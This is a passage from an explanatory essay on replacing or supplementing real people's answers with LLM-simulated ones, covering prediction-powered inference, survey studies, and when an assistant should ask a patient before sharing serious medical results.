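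One defence of simulation is that real participation often falls far short of this ideal. Few patients may come to a hospital's meeting, and those who do may be unlike the rest, whereas a simulated vote could include everyone. Lazar and Manuali accept that politicians often represent voters badly, and that AI representatives could in principle follow voters' preferences more faithfully. Agnew and colleagues accept that much of what is called participation gives people no real power. People lose less when simulation replaces participation of that kind. For example, a worker who labels chatbot replies for pay has some power to refuse or complain, but far less influence to lose than a voter.

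How much the argument matters therefore depends on the decision. Lazar and Manuali say that equality and control matter much more for the state's use of force than for the way chatbots talk. The argument matters fairly little for the hospital's default way of reporting results, because any patient can change it for herself. It matters more for a rule about what the assistant tells relatives, since patients and relatives may want different things and one side may not get what it wants.

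People may also be willing to give up their say, as they do when they delegate their own decisions. Agnew and colleagues accept this possibility, but think a representative process would first ask people whether they are willing. Some patients would refuse, and the majority can't consent on their behalf, so a hospital that used a simulated vote would still need to let those patients vote themselves.

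## How many real answers can simulations save, and when must people still be asked?

A hospital that wants to estimate its patients' views, rather than get a decision from them, can simulate all of its patients and ask only some. It can then measure how far the simulated answers are from the real ones for the patients it asked, and use that error to correct the simulated answers for the rest. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Sociologists call a study that mixes real and simulated answers in this way a *mixed subjects design*.

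### Correcting simulations with real answers

Suppose the hospital has 5,000 patients and wants to know what share would choose the blunt version of a serious result.

1. It simulates all 5,000 patients.
2. It picks 200 of them at random and asks them. They are the calibration sample.
3. It compares the real and simulated answers of those 200. If 65% of the simulations chose the blunt version but only 54% of the patients did, the simulations are 11 points too high.
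4. It subtracts this error from the simulated share among the other 4,800. If that share is 62%, the estimate is 51%.

This works even with a badly biased model, as Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*. A bias towards bluntness raises the simulated share by about the same amount in both groups, so the subtraction removes it.

The real answers alone would have given 54%. The method lowers that estimate because the simulations chose bluntness more often for the 200 sampled patients than for everyone else (65% against 62%), which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many patients who like bluntness.

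How much the hospital should rely on this hint depends on how well the simulations tell patients apart. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

estimate = real share in sample + λ × (simulated share among the others − simulated share in sample)

A weight of 1 gives the 51% above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulations. If real and simulated answers have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight here is about a half, which gives an estimate of 52.5%. But if the correlation were only 0.2, a weight of 1 would make the estimate's variance about 1.6 times as large as with the real answers alone, so the hospital would be better off without the simulations.

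With the best weight, the variance is

(s²/n) × (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

where s² is the variance of people's real answers, n is the number of real answers, N is the number of additional people simulated but not asked, and r is the correlation between simulated and real answers. The first part, s²/n, is the variance with no simulations at all. If N is very large, n real answers do the work of n/(1 − r²). The table shows what this means for the hospital's 200 answers when patients are evenly split.

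| Correlation | Real answers that 200 are worth | Gain | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0% | 3.5 points |
| 0.2 | 208 | 4% | 3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 267 | 33% | 3.1 points |
| 0.7 | 392 | 96% | 2.5 points |

The digital twins in the Columbia study had a correlation of about 0.2. At that level, 200 real answers plus answers from any number of twins would be about as informative as 208 real answers, so it would be simpler to ask eight more patients.

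Simulating more people helps only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.5, the 200 real answers are as informative as 229 if the hospital simulates another 200 patients, 263 if it simulates another 4,800, and never more than 267. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) add in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that for a yes-or-no question with yes-or-no predictions, no other unbiased method can give a more precise estimate from the same predictions in a large sample.

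### Gains in real surveys

Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys, the GSS and the National Health Interview Survey. The additional people came from the American Community Survey, which records age, education, income and similar facts for more than three million people, but not their opinions.

Using conventional statistical models trained on earlier years' answers was equivalent, on average, to adding 7.5% more interviews to the GSS and 12.2% more to the health survey. The best language models were equivalent to adding only 2.8% and 2.6%. For the GSS, which had 3,544 participants, 2.8% is about 100 extra interviews. That is a useful saving because national survey interviews are expensive, but it is far too small to replace the participants. The gains were generally larger for health than for opinions, perhaps because age and income predict someone's health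 better than their politics.

The language models were fairly small or dated, such as GPT-5-mini, and were given only demographic facts, so better models with richer profiles might add more. Language models also have an advantage on new questions, because there are no earlier answers to train a conventional model on. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health with a correlation of 0.44, and a conventional model had to be trained on about 1,000 people's answers to do as well.

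*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used only 100 real answers per question. The three questions were about how much people eat, how their standard of living compares with their parents', and whether Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of decisions. Without correction, four ways of simulating the answers were off by 35% to 86% on average. With correction and a well-chosen weight, the errors fell to 3–5%.

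Even without the simulations, 100 real answers would have given a fairly accurate estimate. On average, adding the simulations made those 100 answers worth between 101 and 107. The largest gain, 14%, came on the question about eating, where the simulations drew on what the same people had said they ate on an earlier occasion. When the researchers gave the simulations full weight, the real answers were worth about a third less than with no simulations, or even less.

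Krsteski and colleagues also compared ways to use a fixed number of real answers. The estimates were better when most of the answers went into the correction, although many developers would use all of them to fine-tune the model. If the hospital has several questions, it also has to divide its real answers among them. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes a way to choose this division before anyone has answered.

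### Why resembling people isn't enough

The formula includes the correlation between real and simulated answers but not the simulations' average error. Wang, Hunt and colleagues tested the implications in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (September 2026). They call simulations *statistically substitutable* if they let researchers collect fewer human answers without making an estimate less precise or less valid.

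Their first test used the Twin-2K-500 participants and the dataset's digital twins, built with GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers reconstructed 12 behavioural studies, each comparing people's answers to two versions of a task. If one version raises everybody's answers, real and simulated answers will be correlated for that reason alone. So the researchers subtracted the average for each version, then checked whether the twins' answers predicted who had answered above or below it. The table shows five of the studies, with effects in standard deviations.

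| Study | Effect on people | Effect on twins | Person-level correlation | Largest possible cut in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: a choice described as losses or gains | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| Anchoring: guessing a tree's height after a high or low number | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |
| Sunk cost: having already paid for something or not | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 | 0.0% |
| Myside bias: mirror-image policies from opposite political sides | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
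| Proportion dominance: a benefit described as 98% or as 500 lives | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |

In seven of the 12 studies, the effect on the twins went in the same direction as the effect on people. In the framing study it was also about the right size. But among people who saw the same version in that study, the twins' answers gave almost no information about who would answer above or below the average. Across the 12 studies, the median correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was 0.028, and only two studies exceeded 0.1.

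Wang and colleagues then tested whether twins could make up for the missing people if a study recruited only 90% of its planned sample. This requires a correlation of about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1), and the highest of the 12 correlations was 0.26. In 500 repetitions for each study, the twins never made up the difference. With a much smaller planned sample of 128 people, the twins met the researchers' criteria for success in 18% of repetitions for proportion dominance, 3% for myside bias, and 1% or fewer for the rest. Most of these successes were probably luck, since a small sample sometimes makes a correlation look stronger than it is.

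One explanation is that the twins' profiles had little to do with these tasks. The second test therefore used a subject on which people's political party should strongly predict their answers. In 2020, Moore-Berg and colleagues had asked 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans to rate how warmly they felt towards each party and how civilised they thought its members were, and then to guess the other side's ratings. Each side thought the other was about twice as hostile as it was. Wang and colleagues had six models simulate these answers and measured four gaps between one party's guesses and the other's actual ratings. Among the real respondents, these gaps were between 24 and 38 points.

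| Model | Average error in the gaps (points) | Person-level correlation | Cut in variance if the best weight were known | Cut in variance with the weight learned from 115 real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3 | 0.222 | 6.0% | −7.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.8 | 0.190 | 4.1% | −1.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.8 | 0.187 | 6.9% | −17.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.0 | 0.195 | 5.6% | −13.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 69.4 | 0.111 | 2.2% | −308.1% |
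| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 0.017 | 0.4% | −18.9% |

The correlations were higher than in most of the first 12 studies, but still low. The negative numbers in the last column mean that adding the simulations made the estimate noisier than using the real answers alone. With so few real answers, the researchers couldn't work out the right weight accurately enough to benefit from it.

These losses partly reflect how the researchers set up the test. They learned the correction from Moore-Berg's participants but applied it to simulations of a different group, who had never answered these questions. Using a different group magnifies any error in the weight. A hospital that samples its own patients wouldn't have this problem. But even when the researchers used only the original participants and gave the simulations full weight, only GPT-5.4 reduced the variance at every sample size, by between 2.5%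 and 5.5%. More detailed profiles didn't reliably help either. Qwen3.8's uncorrected gaps were further from the real ones when it was given a written summary of each person than when it was given only the person's party.

Real answers were much better at correcting the averages. In the second group, using 500 of them cut GPT-5.4's average error on the gaps from 26 points to 4, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 47 to 3. GPT-4.1-mini started out much worse but ended up slightly closer, which suggests that the final accuracy came almost entirely from the real answers.

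Wang and colleagues conclude that resembling people is neither sufficient nor necessary for saving human answers. The framing study shows that it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary because a consistent error can be corrected. If simulated patients always rated their wish for detail exactly two points higher than the real patients do, their average would be badly wrong, but a small calibration sample would reveal the gap, and subtracting it would make the simulations perfect. In the proportion dominance study, the twins got the direction of the effect wrong and were still the most useful of the 12. A hospital that collects no real answers can't make this correction, so the average error matters a great deal there.

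The first test used twins built with one dated model and measured reactions to unusual tasks. Simulations of settled attitudes may save more. The Stanford study's best prompted simulations reached a correlation of 0.64 on GSS questions with ordered answers, which would make 100 real answers worth up to about 170. But everyone simulated had first completed a two-hour interview and a long survey, so it would have been cheaper to ask them the question. Simulation saves money only if the interviews and surveys already exist or will be used for many questions.

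### What the correction can't fix

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, but not the prediction for any particular patient. If the simulations choose bluntness 11 percentage points too often, the hospital knows that at least 11 in every 100 predictions are wrong, but not which ones. An assistant that has to tell one woman about her biopsy can't use the correction to find out whether the prediction for her is right.

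The average may also be wrong for a group within the hospital even when it is right for the hospital as a whole. Pew's simulated panel often made opposite errors about Republicans and Democrats, so a single correction for everyone would have left most of those errors in place. Wei and Zhu recommend checking the predictions and the correction separately in each group that matters. If a group makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients, a random sample of 200 will include about 20 of them, and the margin of error on 20 answers is about 22 percentage points either way. The hospital would have to ask more people from its smaller groups, so it can save the fewest questions for the patients whom simulations represent worst.

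The correction also depends on who answers the survey. If frightened patients ignore it, their views will be missing from the calibration sample, and the method cannot detect this.

### When should an assistant ask its own user?

For a single user, the assistant needs to decide whether its prediction is good enough to act on. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple rule for this, using digital twins of 88 people who answer surveys for pay. A twin filled in an answer if the model gave it a probability above 75%, and otherwise left the question to the person.

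The twins answered the 51% of questions on which the model was confident. Those answers were still off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, but the model's predictions for the questions left to people would have been off by about 1.48, so its confidence was somewhat informative. Only 5.7% of participants said they fully trusted their twin. The study used GPT-4o, and newer models may judge their own accuracy better.

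Confidence alone is a poor rule, however, because it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected result of acting now with the expected result of asking first, minus the burden of the question. Suppose giving the odds to a patient who didn't want them does 100 units of harm. Leaving them out for a patient who did want them does 10, because she can ask. Answering a question is a burden of 2 units.

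| The assistant's prediction | Expected harm of a blunt reply | Expected harm of a gentle reply | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% likely to want the blunt version | 10 | 9 | 2 | Ask |
| 90% likely to want the gentle version | 90 | 1 | 2 | Be gentle |

The assistant is equally confident in both rows, but it should ask only in the first, where acting on its prediction risks a mistake it can't undo. It shouldn't ask her how to word an appointment reminder if a wrong guess would do one unit of harm, even if it had no idea which wording she preferred.

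Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this method on planning household tasks. It satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could correct a mistake afterwards with little effort, the method often detected that a question would add nothing. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at this, and asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. All the users were simulated, though, and the method relies on the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Suchecki and Florès's results suggest that an assistant could easily underestimate its chance of being wrong and ask too rarely.

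Whether to ask also depends on why the assistant is uncertain. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?*, point out that a 70% prediction may come from years of one person's choices or from what people like her usually do. If it comes from other people's behavior, the assistant should ask her what she prefers. If it comes from her own choices, she may want different things on different days, and another general question won't change that. The assistant could then choose the option that is easiest to undo, or ask only when the consequences are serious. It could also tell her when a suggestion is based mostly on other people. An and colleagues haven't tested this proposal on users.

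When an assistant knows almost nothing about a new user, it can learn much more from some questions than from others. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) chooses the comparisons expected to reveal most about which earlier users the new one resembles, then predicts from those users' choices. A question that splits people evenly provides one bit of information, while one that 90% of people answer the same way provides about half a bit. But an informative question may still be useless. For example, patients may split evenly on whether they like bullet points, but the answer won't help the assistant decide whether to mention survival odds.

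A stored answer can also stop being true, and people seem to expect an assistant to notice. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed people 500 conversations in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. In some conversations the user had clearly stated a preference, while in others a later remark cast doubt on the preference or showed that it had changed. The researchers then had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, write their own replies.

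| The stated preference | People who preferred a reply that acted on it | Models' replies that mainly acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Still holds | 90.4% | 83% |
| Is in doubt | 8.5% | 59% |
| Has changed | 6.2% | 52% |

When a preference was in doubt, people wanted the assistant to ask, check or offer alternatives, but only 37% of the models' replies did so. The models picked a suitable reply 82% of the time when choosing from a list, so they could mostly recognise the right approach but often didn't use it unprompted. Describing the options in the prompt or supplying the user's history of preferences didn't reliably fix this. Extra training solved only part of the problem.

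So if a patient once asked for every detail of a blood test, but last week stopped her assistant halfway through explaining a scan, the assistant would probably still give her every detail of her biopsy. For now, developers shouldn't let the model decide when to ask about something this serious. They could write a rule that requires it to ask.

### A procedure for deciding

These findings suggest six things to check before using a prediction in place of a person's answer. The first can be enough to decide whether to use the prediction. The next two determine how accurate the prediction has to be, and the last three indicate how accurate it is likely to be.

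1. *Authority.* If the matter needs someone's consent, or binds people who have a claim to a say in it, ask them. A prediction can help to prepare the question but can't answer it. If only information is needed, continue.
2. *Stakes.* If a wrong guess would cost the person less than the trouble of answering, use the prediction.
3. *Reversibility.* If the person would notice a mistake and could easily undo it, act on the prediction and make it easy to correct. A mistake that the person can't see doesn't count as reversible.
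4. *Novelty.* Look for answers that the same person has given to closely related questions. If there are none, the prediction is mostly a guess about people like them. *PrefDisco* (2025) notes that one user can want different things when asking the same medical question in two contexts, so even a related answer may not carry over.
5. *Distance from the majority.* Check how often the person's past answers differed from the model's generic ones, and how large the errors were for similar people in a calibration sample. Simulations do worst with people who depart from the majority, so someone who often does so should get more questions.
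6. *Age of the data.* Check when the person gave the answers and what has happened since. Simulated opinions can be out of date, and a serious diagnosis may change more in a day than the previous two years did.

If the stakes are high and any of the last three checks raises doubts, the assistant should ask. For a question about a whole population, the hospital should do the last three checks using a fresh calibration sample with enough people from each group.

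### Applying it to three cases

The case of the patient with the biopsy report fails nearly every check. The decision is hers, and once she learns the odds, she can't unlearn them. The question is new to her, and her assistant's records come mostly from before she was ill. So the assistant should ask her before it opens the report.

If she hasn't answered by the time the report arrives, the assistant should choose the option that is easiest to undo. It could tell her that the result is there and let her decide whether to read it now, hear a summary or speak to her doctor first. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to use only the preferences a user has stated and neutral defaults for everything else. This rule is sensible for most subjects, but there is no neutral way to tell someone she has cancer, so the safest default is to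 leave the next step to her.

In the second case, the hospital has drafted a rule about what the assistant may tell relatives and wants to find its weaknesses before consulting patients. Simulation is a good choice here because the hospital needs only information, the draft is not yet in force, and real patients can correct any mistakes during the consultation. Simulated patients and relatives could read the draft, say what they find unclear and raise objections. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this approach "simulate-then-validate" in *This human study did not involve human subjects* and consider it suitable for exploratory work.

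The hospital should still expect simulations to raise objections that real people don't have and to miss some that they do. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison of language models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Simulated panels also leave out some real opinions. An objection from a simulated relative is therefore a good reason to reread the draft, but the hospital shouldn't drop a question from the consultation just because no simulated relative objected. If the hospital also wants to know what share of patients support the rule, it needs real answers, and simulations are worth adding only if a pilot shows that they can distinguish supporters from opponents.

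The third case is the final decision on that rule, which will bind patients and relatives who disagree about it. Suppose the hospital estimates that 52% of patients support the rule, using 200 real answers and simulated answers that have a correlation of 0.5 with real ones. The margin of error would be about 6 points, so the hospital couldn't tell which side would win. A larger sample or a clearer majority could settle that, but the estimate still wouldn't give anyone a say in the decision. The hospital should hold a real vote or let patients and relatives choose representatives to decide.

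Predictions can still improve that vote. If they suggest that patients who rarely come to meetings would object to the rule, the hospital can make a special effort to reach them before the vote. For assistants that several people share, An and colleagues similarly recommend asking the person whose preference is missing instead of assuming that they agree with whoever uses the assistant most.
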